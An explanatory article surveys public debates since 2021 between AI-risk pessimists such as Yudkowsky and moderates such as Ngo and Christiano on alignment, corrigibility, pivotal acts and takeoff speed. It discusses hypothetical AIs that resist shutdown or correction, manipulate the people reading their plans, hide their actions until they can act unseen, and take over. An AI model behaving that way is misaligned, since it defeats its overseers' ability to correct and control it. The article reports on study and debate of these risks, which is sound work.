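# Debates on record between alignment pessimists and moderates since 2021

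## What are these debates, and who took part?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree about how likely advanced AI is to wipe out humanity. Since 2021 they have argued much of this in public, in chat logs, written replies, book reviews and debates before an audience. Most of the argument concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Developers train a modern AI system until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its aims into it directly, and they cannot easily tell whether it has learned the intended aim or another that produces the same behaviour during training. The fear is that a very capable system with the wrong aim would pursue it and resist correction. Journalists sometimes use the word "alignment" more broadly. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026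 guide to the factions, includes agreement with human values and with safety rules.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though writers set the threshold differently. Scott Alexander, a blogger who took part in one of the later exchanges, defines it in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives an even chance of reaching it by 2034. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The period when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it is called takeoff. In a slow or "soft" takeoff, the effects of AI on the world grow gradually and more or less predictably. In a fast or "hard" takeoff, the change is quick and takes people by surprise, leaving them little time to notice and repair a misaligned system.

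The debaters also use the word "crux", borrowed from online argument, for a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. Two people who never find one can argue for hours without addressing the source of their disagreement. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found one sixteen minutes into the first of the 2021 chat logs. Ngo had suggested that people might use an early AGI to make faster progress on alignment itself. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do this would already be operating in extremely dangerous territory, and that it would make more sense to use a less dangerous one for some other purpose first. Ngo wrote that this seemed like a crux for him, so he would have become much less hopeful if Yudkowsky had persuaded him of it.

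### Pessimists and moderates

The pessimists, chiefly Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, think that alignment will very probably fail under anything like present methods, and that human extinction is the likely result. The moderates take AI catastrophe seriously but think the odds of avoiding it are much better. Both labels are for convenience, and people in the field use others. For example, Shah (2022), in *Alignment Newsletter 171*, wrote of "optimists" and "pessimists", with both words in quotation marks.

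Calling the moderates "optimists" would mislead a newcomer, because nearly everyone on both sides thinks a catastrophe is possible. Ngo opened his first conversation with Yudkowsky by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs seems very difficult. Outsiders can mistake the two camps for one. Texas Public Radio groups Yudkowsky with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and a moderate, as "effective altruists", members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible for humanity in the long term. It reports that rival factions deride the movement's members as "AI Doomers". A few participants don't share the worry about catastrophe. In October 2023 Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argued that alignment was basically solved already, in a debate that his opponent Liron Shapira has since republished under the title *AI alignment is solved*.

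Published estimates of the chance of disaster vary widely, and they do not all measure the same thing. In 2023 Paul Christiano, the moderate who argued with Yudkowsky at greatest length about the pace of AI progress, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* divides this into 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build. Christiano estimates takeover and mass death separately. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, with takeover responsible for about half of that, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same period. He told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, and said that he gives different numbers on different days.

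Yudkowsky "rejects a polite percentage", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In September 2021 he called the situation "incredibly grim", and in his first conversation with Ngo he wrote of "unlikely cases where we survive at all". His 2025 book with Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

That title is a claim about what will happen if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Christiano's 22% is an overall estimate that already allows for whatever people will do to prevent a takeover. Pressed on this by a commenter, he said that his 15% for human-built systems would be more like 50% if people made no effort to avoid takeover. That figure is closer to a like-for-like comparison, and the two men still differ widely. Among people outside these debates, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate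 and pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times.

### The participants

The main speakers on the pessimists' side all come from MIRI, a nonprofit that began working on the alignment problem long before AI companies did. Yudkowsky is the best known of them. Soares moderated the 2021 conversations and spoke in several. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, took part in some of the later ones and prepared the logs for publication.

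Most of the moderates had worked for a company that builds AI or a foundation that funds safety research. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). By December 2021 he was at the Alignment Research Center, which develops ways to align future machine-learning systems, and was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed Ngo about his report, which analyses the risks of AGI from first principles, and about his conversations with Yudkowsky.

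*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the jobs people held when the logs came out. Ngo had by then moved to OpenAI. Rohin Shah was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and wrote the newsletter that many researchers used to follow the field. Ajeya Cotra was at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, where she had developed "biological anchors", a method that forecasts powerful AI from estimates of the computation used by brains or evolution. Carl Shulman was at the Future of Humanity Institute.

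Karnofsky founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By September 2026 he was working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Joe Carlsmith also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. He wrote the report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, on which Soares published comments in 2021. In Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, he said that he works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself.

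Others joined for an exchange or two. The investor Jaan Tallinn and the researcher Beth Barnes appear in the 2021 logs. Geoffrey Irving, Yudkowsky's opponent in 2026, had spent years at AI laboratories and at the British government's AI Security Institute. Reed interviewed him that June for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* and describes him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on neglected areas of safety research.

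### The 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky had argued in this way before. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects a long series of blog posts from late 2008 in which he and the economist Robin Hanson disputed whether AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly.

The 2021 conversations took place on Discord, a chat service, in channels that MIRI set up for them. Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September in live text chat, with Soares as moderator. Ngo and Soares kept running summaries in shared documents, on which the others commented, and the published record includes both the summaries and the comments. More people joined over the following weeks. Shah and Yudkowsky talked in mid-November, and Christiano and Yudkowsky sent their last messages on 27 November.

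MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". According to the preface to the first log, the editors corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, links and figures, and reordered some messages so that replies followed the remarks they answered. They cut nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to appear. Bensinger edited and posted the transcripts, and Matthew Graves helped format them, according to Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

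MIRI began publishing the series in November 2021 on its blog and on three forums used by people in the field: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. It grouped the logs into one part that mainly features Ngo and Yudkowsky, one that mainly features Christiano and Yudkowsky, and one with various speakers. The series also includes pieces that aren't chat logs, such as Yudkowsky's invented dialogue about forecasting and Karnofsky's essay of 23 December in reply. The final log, Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, is dated 2 March 2022 on MIRI's site. MIRI closed the series by inviting readers to put questions to Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah in an open session.

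The logs are raw, which makes them harder to quote fairly. Yudkowsky added two notes to the first one before it came out. In one, he called the format experimental and admitted that he can look evasive early on, because he had come with things to say and Ngo had come with questions. In the other, he asked readers not to describe anything he said as his "main" idea or "key" point, because he picks his arguments to fit whatever the other person finds hard to accept, and a point that is important in one conversation may matter little in the next. He recommended writing "Eliezer replied that..." instead.

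### The main exchanges, 2021 to 2026

After the 2021 series, Alexander and Yudkowsky held one more chat in the same format, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. Much of the rest of the debate happened in writing. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and Christiano answered with a list of his own. That summer Soares wrote about a "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its alignment does not, and replies continued well into 2023. Karnofsky wrote up a disagreement with Soares in March 2023. The 2025 book prompted a round of reviews.

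Yudkowsky and Irving debated live in August 2026 at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment research. They began by taking turns stating beliefs and using the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) produced the written record, *Transcript*, by merging the output of five transcription services with the help of an AI model and then spending about six hours correcting the result manually.

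| Date | Participants | Format | Question in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September–October 2021 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Discord chat | How hard is it to align an AI powerful enough to protect the world from other AIs? |
| September–November 2021 | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Discord chat | Will AI progress be gradual or sudden? |
| 21–22 September 2021 | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Discord chat | How far can trend lines predict AI progress and its economic effects? |
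| October and December 2021 | Yudkowsky, Karnofsky | Invented dialogue and written reply | Do biological anchors tell us anything about when AGI will arrive? |
| November 2021 | Shah, Yudkowsky | Discord chat | Why might an AI's alignment carry over to new situations less readily than its abilities? |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky, Christiano | Written list and written reply | Do the known difficulties make disaster the overwhelmingly likely outcome? |
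| 2022–2023 | Soares, Pope and others | Essays and replies | Will alignment fail when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise? |
| 2022, published 2023 | Alexander, Yudkowsky | Online chat | How hard is it to get the right goals into an AGI? |
| March 2023 | Karnofsky, Soares | Conversation, written up by Karnofsky | Can people train an AI to do alignment research before it becomes dangerous? |
| October 2023 | Pope, Shapira | Live audio debate on Twitter | Have present training methods basically solved alignment? |
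| From September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, with various reviewers | Book and reviews | Would superintelligence built with present methods kill everyone? |
| August 2026 | Irving, Yudkowsky | 90-minute debate before an audience | How hard is it to align a superintelligence, and can people supervise AIs more capable than themselves? |

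## Must an AI that solves very hard problems pursue goals dangerously?

In 2021 Yudkowsky thought an AI that could solve very hard problems would pursue goals dangerously, unless its builders knew far more than anyone does about how to prevent it. Ngo thought people could get a lot of useful work out of AIs before the danger arose, perhaps enough to solve the alignment problem. They argued about this on 5 and 8 September and returned to it in later sessions.

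Ngo and Yudkowsky began by discussing what the first people to build AGI would do with it. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, very few groups would have the technology for the first three months to two years. Once too many had it, somebody would increase an AI's power until it destroyed the world, so one of the early groups would have to stop everyone else before then. Yudkowsky calls using an AI to do this a pivotal act. It has to be something people can't do without AI, because otherwise they could do it today.

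His stock example is an AI that designs molecule-sized, self-replicating machines, which spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the chips developers use to train modern AI. He said he didn't plan to do this. Such machines would have to cope with the whole outdoor world, so the task would be harder to align than the one he had in mind. He used the example to show how much power a pivotal act takes and how far it lies outside ordinary politics.

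Ngo agreed to argue within this framework, though he remarked that it "builds in doom by default". Much of the later argument depends on it. Yudkowsky offered to build a very safe rock for anyone who could save the world with one, to make the point that if the world needs a pivotal act, an AI that is safe because it is weak doesn't help.

### Search, and what is dangerous about it

In these conversations, "consequentialism" means choosing actions by searching for those that bring about a given outcome, and is unrelated to the ethical theory. In Yudkowsky's most careful description, the searcher considers possible actions, works out the result of each, and scores the results to find an action whose result scores high.

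A cat steers toward outcomes in a modest way, since it tends to end up with the mouse wherever the two start. Yudkowsky said that each failed pounce adjusts small parts of the cat's brain, and that the cat later acts on those adjustments without planning. Nobody could point to one place in the brain where the searching happens. People also picture plans and compare them, which he gave as part of the reason humans have spaceships and cats do not.

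Ngo asked whether writing a poem counts as planning, since a poet may look only a few words ahead and still finish with something highly polished. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at a search, and that a strong enough search is dangerous however it works. To show that the danger doesn't require a scheming mind, he described a malfunctioning time machine that has no desires or malice but emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the time machine emits the design for them. He argued that if killing the programmers would help, that is a fact about the world, and any sufficiently good search for paperclips will find it.

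In Shah's reconstruction of the argument, developers keep selecting for AIs that can do impressive things, and eventually get AIs that reason about consequences in a general way. But this selection doesn't determine which goals the reasoning serves, so they may be the wrong ones, and for most goals it helps to survive and gain power. Shah agreed emphatically that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger and that people will end up building AIs that do it. He disagreed about the goals, which he thought had a non-trivial chance of being good enough to avoid catastrophe without much effort on alignment.

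Soares noted that the mathematics behind Yudkowsky's view implies that an effective plan points strongly in some direction, but not which one. Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect the direction to be wrong. He said that when people optimise hard for one thing, they get other things that went along with it during training. He and Ngo discussed this only briefly, which left a gap in the argument.

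### Deep and shallow patterns

By 2021 AIs had beaten the best humans at chess and Go and predicted the shapes of proteins without showing any tendency to take over the world. Ngo saw this as a trend, while Yudkowsky attributed it to how those systems worked. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, seemed to him a huge collection of "memorized shallow patterns", each useful in situations close to those in its training. Deep patterns, by contrast, also work on unfamiliar problems. For example, evolution selected our ancestors for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the abilities that resulted later let humans build nuclear power plants.

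He compared this to driving. It is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but couldn't drive blue ones well after a few alterations. Its builders might train it to refuse blue cars, but they couldn't keep it from having the ability just by never showing it one. He thought that an AI good enough at almost any profitable or world-saving task would likewise be able to take over the world after a few alterations.

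Yudkowsky saw mathematics as a partial exception. He said a system that proved theorems by combining enormous memory with deep search might do so without the dangerous kind of generality. If a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would want everyone to work on it immediately. Empirical science worried him more, because people must judge its results, whereas a computer can check a proof. A scientific AI must also form hypotheses about the real world, and if it designs experiments, it must search for actions whose effects would distinguish between those hypotheses. He thought an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be safer than an active scientist, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that kind of analysis.

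An AI that excels at mathematics is not evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Later that month, when he and Ngo annotated a document setting out Ngo's views, Yudkowsky wrote that he was fine with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, before the world ends. He was "not so fine" with an AI designing nanomachinery that factories made of proteins could build. He thought these were different orders of problem, and that only nanomachinery offered a path to a pivotal act.

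In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what mental steps it would take to invent such machines. Yudkowsky was reluctant to be specific because he did not want to help anyone build AGI, but he said that an inventor has to discard generalisations that used to work, find new ways to represent a question, and decide which questions to ask. The inventor also has to do this in fields where it is impractical to simulate a billion training examples. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, had no machinery for inventing or using new concepts. Yudkowsky thought anything able to do all this would probably notice that the world contains humans.

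He could imagine the alternative, a shallow scientist that had ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He said this would surprise him, but he couldn't absolutely rule it out.

Ngo repeatedly left out qualifications of this sort in his summaries, and Yudkowsky put them back, objecting to the words "will" and "need to". Yudkowsky's claim was about what people will build first, with methods like today's and little time. He thought that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple methods that really work, could even build a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five.

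### Why such a search resists correction

Developers want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In notes written after the second session, Soares gave the clearest account of why Yudkowsky thinks this is hard.

Soares's notes start with what makes a plan effective. A plan fails if its parts undo each other. For example, trading five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges leaves the planner an orange short. To the extent that a plan avoids such mistakes, it behaves as though consistent preferences govern it. Soares compared such a plan to a laser, in which all the light travels in step. The plan must also handle surprises, refocusing the beam if there is fog in the way and redirecting it to the target if someone has put up a mirror.

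The analogy compares an AI's plan to a laser beam. Shutting the AI down scatters the beam, and changing its goals puts a mirror in its path. The designers therefore want a plan that overcomes nearly every kind of interference but yields to theirs. Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY". He thought it conveyed that corrigibility, or accepting shutdown and correction, conflicts with being a powerful planner, though one might have expected the two properties to be independent.

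Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly experience. He described people at a workshop spending several days inventing systems that would let their operators press a shutdown button, without steering them towards or away from pressing it. Each suggestion failed. He was scornful of papers that claimed a solution. In his caricature, the researchers take a system that can learn only from situations it has already been in, train it without any shutdowns, and find that it hasn't learned to avoid them. That result need not carry over to an AI that could imagine a shutdown before one happened. The workshop shows that some capable people failed to solve the problem in several days, not that every approach would fail. Yudkowsky himself claimed only that this was true by a strong default.

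Ngo suggested making obedience itself the goal, which seemed to him as plausible a goal for a mind as paperclips. If developers trained an agent on plenty of data that rewarded obedience, he expected a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct, which people sometimes override but which makes "a pretty good starting point". Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. Evolution optimised for fitness but produced creatures that hardly think about it. Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have pointed them at it directly. His reply matters because a language model does learn a concept of obedience from its training data. Yudkowsky admitted that training a neural network differs from natural selection, but still expected the same kind of failure.

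Yudkowsky also thought rules were a worse fit than goals for a mind that has to be effective. Pursuing a simple goal in a complicated world takes complicated behaviour, which a mind capable of search can work out as it goes. A rulebook that did as well would need an unmanageable number of rules. Ngo accepted this and withdrew his original claim, that something like following rules comes naturally to minds, as far too general. They left the comparison between obedience and paperclips for the next session, where Ngo proposed starting with a different topic.

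### Ngo's case for intelligence without broad aims

Ngo argued that humans are a misleading guide to AI. He thought people want power largely because wanting it resembled things they had evolved to do, such as running a tribe. Humans evolved in bodies, in harsh surroundings and among rivals. Their genes also pass on very little knowledge, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours quick and general learners. Developers who train a neural network on scientific problems apply none of these pressures. Yudkowsky agreed that genes pass on little knowledge and that this made humans more inclined to pursue goals.

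Ngo imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might interpret data brilliantly and still lose track of what it was doing after a week, because its training had never rewarded long memory. Yudkowsky had already included such limits in his own list of precautions, but he doubted they would hold by themselves. He cited a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of words) but could handle passages of about 4,000.

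Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to agreement over a system of modest ability. Yudkowsky thought that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on things like mathematics, would "proooobably" not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo replied that evolution has done very little to make humans good at science, so it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's level of ability in science than one with that level of ability in conquest. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that anyone who doesn't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how much easier it is.

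In his document of 25 September, Ngo tried to support the point with chimpanzees. Because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two lines separated fairly recently, he doubted that humans had acquired a new thinking algorithm. He attributed the difference to bigger brains, small changes that make us better at learning from each other, and the culture we grow up in. On this view, chimpanzees have reasonably general intelligence that evolution did not shape for science, and an AI trained only to answer questions would likewise find it hard to apply its intelligence to influencing the world, even if it answered them as well as a person.

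Barnes, commenting on the draft, found the analogy unintuitive because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. This is a serious weakness in the analogy, since an AI that answers questions about how to get things done has already learned most of what it would need to do them. Yudkowsky asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without giving the AI a dangerously general engine, and Ngo didn't name one.

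In the same document, Ngo divided training into learning from text and other recorded data, reinforcement learning on limited tasks, and reinforcement learning towards long-term goals in rich environments. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from the last of these, which he thought was a long way off because feedback on long-term results arrives slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to make. Yudkowsky did not expect the difficulty of making environments to hold developers up for long, because setting a hard problem generally takes less effort than solving one.

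Ngo later restated the argument in a testable form. He argued that village idiots have general intelligence, and that AIs will be better than them at scientific research before AGI arrives. It would then be odd if the limit of narrow AI fell in the small space between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit fell below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction. They tried to design a test in which people of low measured ability would study an economics textbook for a month and then compete against GPT-3. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was unfair to the humans and beside the point, since he did not count rearranging other people's sentences as science. They abandoned the test, partly because they could not agree on what would count as evidence.

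### An AI that only prints a plan

Suppose engineers ask an AI only for a printed plan for a factory that makes molecular machines able to disable GPUs. The AI controls no equipment, and the engineers will read the plan and decide whether to carry it out. Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of 8 September discussing systems like this.

Ngo argued that the AI has to reason about consequences to write a good plan, as an engineer would, but does not choose what to print as a means to some end of its own. It would plan just as readily for an imaginary world if the engineers described one. He defined a consequentialist as something that has problem-solving skills and uses them to choose its own actions so as to achieve goals, whereas the plan-printer has only the skills. The danger depends on how much of the AI's effort goes into the engineering and how much into manipulating the people who read the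 result. Ngo accepted that no sharp boundary separates these, but hoped that training could shift the balance to something like 99% engineering and 1% manipulation. Having the AI give only a short outline might also help, because it would leave less room for manipulation.

Yudkowsky began by arguing that a factory design works in the real world only if it anticipates what will go wrong, so whoever or whatever wrote it has searched through possible futures and found a path to a chosen one. "What work are you trying to do, never mind how it gets done?" he asked. He saw no obvious difference between an AI sending DNA sequences directly to a laboratory and engineers retyping them into an email. In both cases the AI's output produces the machines, and if its search aimed at a slightly wrong outcome, the engineers will build the wrong thing.

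Yudkowsky also objected to Ngo's safeguards. He argued that short plans are not necessarily safe, because the danger grows with how hard a plan was to find. A program that prints an instruction to go and save the world is short and harmless, but it is also useless. He also argued that an AI that designs nanomachines and spends only 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. The fraction would have to be so small that the AI never worked out how to do it.

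Yudkowsky conceded that a planner that cared only about hypothetical situations was a coherent idea and noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He objected that training for such a planner might produce one that cared about more than hypotheticals, and that a plan that would kill its readers in an imaginary world might also kill them in this one. His main objection was that someone could describe the actual world to the planner as if it were a hypothetical, which would turn it into the kind of AI the debaters had feared without any internal change. He described the planner as "only one line of outer shell command away" from that.

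Alexander (2022), in *Practically-a-book review*, discussed this exchange on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He imagined that GPT-3 had become infinitely good at predicting text and was asked to continue an account of what a malevolent superintelligence did next in our present situation. It would need an accurate internal model of such an agent, and if anything connected that model to the output, the agent would be free to act. Alexander had once been persuaded by the engineer Eric Drexler's case for "tool AI", which does one thing very well and plans nothing else. He saw Ngo as partly reviving that case, but Yudkowsky's reply changed his mind.

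Shah was less absolute, arguing that an AI that only states plans can cause extinction only if its plans are too complicated for the people carrying them out to see where they lead. Limiting an AI to stating plans therefore does not solve the problem, but it raises the level of intelligence at which the AI could cause extinction. Shah thought this and similar measures might well be enough to get the world as far as a pivotal act.

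For many engineering tasks this is a strong point, because reviewers can check a design that they couldn't have produced. The molecular factory is about the worst case for this argument, and Alexander asked his readers how good they were at reading nanomachine schematics. So the safety of an AI that prints plans depends heavily on whether a plan can be clever enough to change the world's situation and still simple enough for people to check.

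### Governance instead of a pivotal act

Ngo also questioned whether the world needs anything so drastic. In the second session he proposed two gentler acts. AI could help monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could run a joint one without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could produce demonstrations of the danger compelling enough to make leaders hold back progress. Yudkowsky said that monitoring was either politically impossible or, in a form governments would accept, too weak to stop the know-how from spreading. He said that persuading leaders to that extent would take superhuman manipulation, which was about the worst thing to try to align.

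In his September document Ngo made a rough scale of how much competent effort governments had put into past problems. It runs from the bans on chemical and biological weapons, at the bottom, through COVID, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, climate change and the Apollo programme to the two world wars. He then placed possible measures on it, calling these placements wild speculations:

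- For the United States and China to keep any other country from leading in AI would take about as much effort as the weapons bans.
- For the two countries to enforce a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy would take about as much as the fight against climate change.
- A good-faith joint AGI project would take about as much as Apollo.

Yudkowsky called the first estimate wholly false. He argued that hardly anyone made money from chemical weapons and people found them horrible, whereas AI is profitable, and the two powers would have to threaten their former allies with force to keep it from other countries. He thought the effort would be closer to that of the First World War. Shulman agreed that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, and added that the Soviet Union had built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against one. But he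 pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single global supply chain, which depends on one maker of lithography machines, ASML. This shifted Yudkowsky's view somewhat, and the two agreed that if the world lost ASML, it probably couldn't rebuild the capacity within two years but probably could within ten.

In the later conversation, Ngo used nuclear weapons as a precedent. He said an observer like Yudkowsky in the 1930s would have dismissed what happened over the next eighty years as "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky said "maybe", and agreed that the world had handled nuclear weapons surprisingly well. But he said a bomb doesn't produce "streams of gold" that increase as its owner makes it more powerful, and then ignite the atmosphere at some unmarked point. He would be much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if making it stronger brought no extra wealth and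 everyone knew where the fatal threshold lay.

Ngo's estimates did not support his initial optimism. He thought it likely that governments and society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as into COVID, and possible but unlikely that they would match their effort on climate change. On his scale, that is too little for a joint project and probably too little for a ban on autonomous AIs. He acknowledged at the end of the document that the measures needed more effort than he could justify expecting, even allowing for the stronger warnings he thought would come as the danger got closer.

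### What each side granted

That was Ngo's largest concession, and it concerned politics. In the same paragraph he wrote that he had found the arguments about consequentialism "less convincing than I expected", though overall he now thought AI risk was higher than before. He moved a little further in the later conversation, where walking through the steps needed to invent nanotechnology made Yudkowsky's position feel more compelling to him and made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp change. It also made him expect AGI to take longer, which would leave more time to do useful things with narrow systems.

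Yudkowsky mostly conceded possibilities he couldn't rule out. He said that an AI that designs nanomachines from shallow patterns, without ever learning enough to understand the people around it, was "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles". In the third conversation, he told Ngo that the chance of any miracle saving the world was less than 10%, and that much of his pessimism came from how unprepared people were to use one. Ngo then said he was significantly less confident about how much they disagreed, at least about how AI thinks. Yudkowsky also admitted that in his earlier debate with Hanson he had missed how far AI could improve without improving itself, but he denied that this cast doubt on consequentialism, which he thought was a much simpler idea.

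At the end of the later conversation, Soares named two cruxes. One was whether AIs will acquire the deep, general kind of ability in practice, and whether it would take them quickly from harmless to frightening. The other was how easily people could end the period of danger using only politics and harmless AI. Shah wished the debate had spent more time on a narrower version of the second, the claim that an AI weak enough to be safe can't do better alignment research than people. Ngo had called that a crux in the first twenty minutes, but the two sessions that followed were mostly about what consequentialism is. At the end of the later conversation, Ngo said that he needed to work out concrete governance plans and that this would take quite a long time.

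After reading the transcripts, Alexander was convinced that a question-answering AI could turn into an agent by accident, but he had no idea whether the chance was 50% or 99%. He asked Yudkowsky, who replied with a rule of thumb: anything that seems 99% likely to work has perhaps a 50% chance in real life, and anything that a "loony optimist" rates at 60% has less than a 1% chance. The rule describes how people misjudge plans in general, so it gives little help to a reader who shares Alexander's uncertainty about question-answering AI.

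Ngo later accepted that simple heuristics may combine into agents that pursue consequentialist goals. In a forum post under his username, ricraz, he described a gradual spectrum from "heuristic" to "agent". A gradual change still leaves room for his hope of a long period in which AIs are useful but not yet dangerous.

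## Will AI capabilities grow gradually or jump?

How long such a period could last depends on whether AI improves steadily or in leaps. Christiano argued for steady change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky read the essay section by section and typed his objections as he went, and that night he and Christiano argued until past midnight. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed the debate a week later, and Shulman commented on a follow-up.

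### The doubling test

Christiano's essay turned "slow takeoff" into a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. "Complete" means that the four-year interval must end before the one-year doubling begins, since any four years ending in that doubling would also show output doubling.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a year grows by 100%. In 2021, Christiano put world growth at 3–4%, which doubles output in roughly 18 to 23 years, and growth has stayed close to that apart from the rebound after the pandemic. His slow takeoff would therefore be by far the fastest growth in history. He called it slow only by comparison with a world in which little happens until superintelligence arrives.

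Yudkowsky accepted these terms, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He thought it was obvious that no four-year doubling would come before that. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

Both men noticed that the test is lopsided. Christiano could win it years before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could win only after one that left nobody to settle the bet. They considered a milder sign, 10% economic growth in a single year, which Christiano thought very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that growth like that, if AI had clearly caused it, would sound like Christiano's forecast coming true, though his own view did not rule it out.

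### Christiano's case for gradual change

Christiano argued that AI capabilities would grow gradually because people work to improve whatever is profitable. If a certain sum could train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by spending half as much on an AI able to transform the economy, so the weaker AI would be built first. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021 and expected this to reach the trillions. With that much money going into AI, a small team would find few big improvements left to make. He still expected jumps in neglected fields, where one well-funded group can easily overtake everyone else.

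Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI research itself. Suppose people double the abilities of AI systems about once a year, while AIs do a growing share of the work. AIs become the main source of progress when they contribute at roughly the same pace as people, so the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He could not see why AIs would take the lead only once they could double their abilities in ten seconds, because they would have pulled ahead earlier, at a much slower speed.

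If the intervals kept halving (6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on), they would total at most a year. "Gradual" growth in this sense could therefore take only about a year to go from the crossover to something extreme. Christiano considered this near the fast end of what was plausible, because he expected people and AIs working together to outpace AIs alone.

When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, Shulman argued that AI could produce wild acceleration just by speeding up the research that improves AI. He thought it would take a "separate, additional miracle" for somebody to also discover a secret algorithm with no mediocre predecessors at that very moment. Cotra pointed out that Shulman gave catastrophe a higher probability than Christiano did. Christiano thought the danger of misalignment had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff, except that a fast takeoff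 makes it more useful to prepare in advance.

### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors, but argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, physicists had an almost critical pile that produced hardly any net power. A chain reaction dies out if each fission triggers 0.999 further fissions on average, but grows if each triggers 1.001. He thought AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold. An AI's incentives could also change abruptly, because one that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything.

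Yudkowsky also thought everyone could miss the key idea. On his reading, Christiano's picture requires that nobody can spend $1 billion on the right path to AGI before others have spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky had written fiction about a society that works like this, where companies keep vaccine factories ready because somebody calculated the profits to be made in a pandemic. In his view, Covid had shown that Earth doesn't work this way.

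Yudkowsky also did not expect precursors of powerful AI to show up in economic figures. By 2021 researchers could design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. World output combines so many activities and bottlenecks that one clever invention barely moves it. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until an AI was strong enough to ignore the rules. Cotra replied that AI could bring huge gains in chip design, logistics and manufacturing, where regulators interfere much less. Yudkowsky granted that if AI came to drive the whole cycle of chip production, this would be a much bigger part of a takeoff than he usually pictured.

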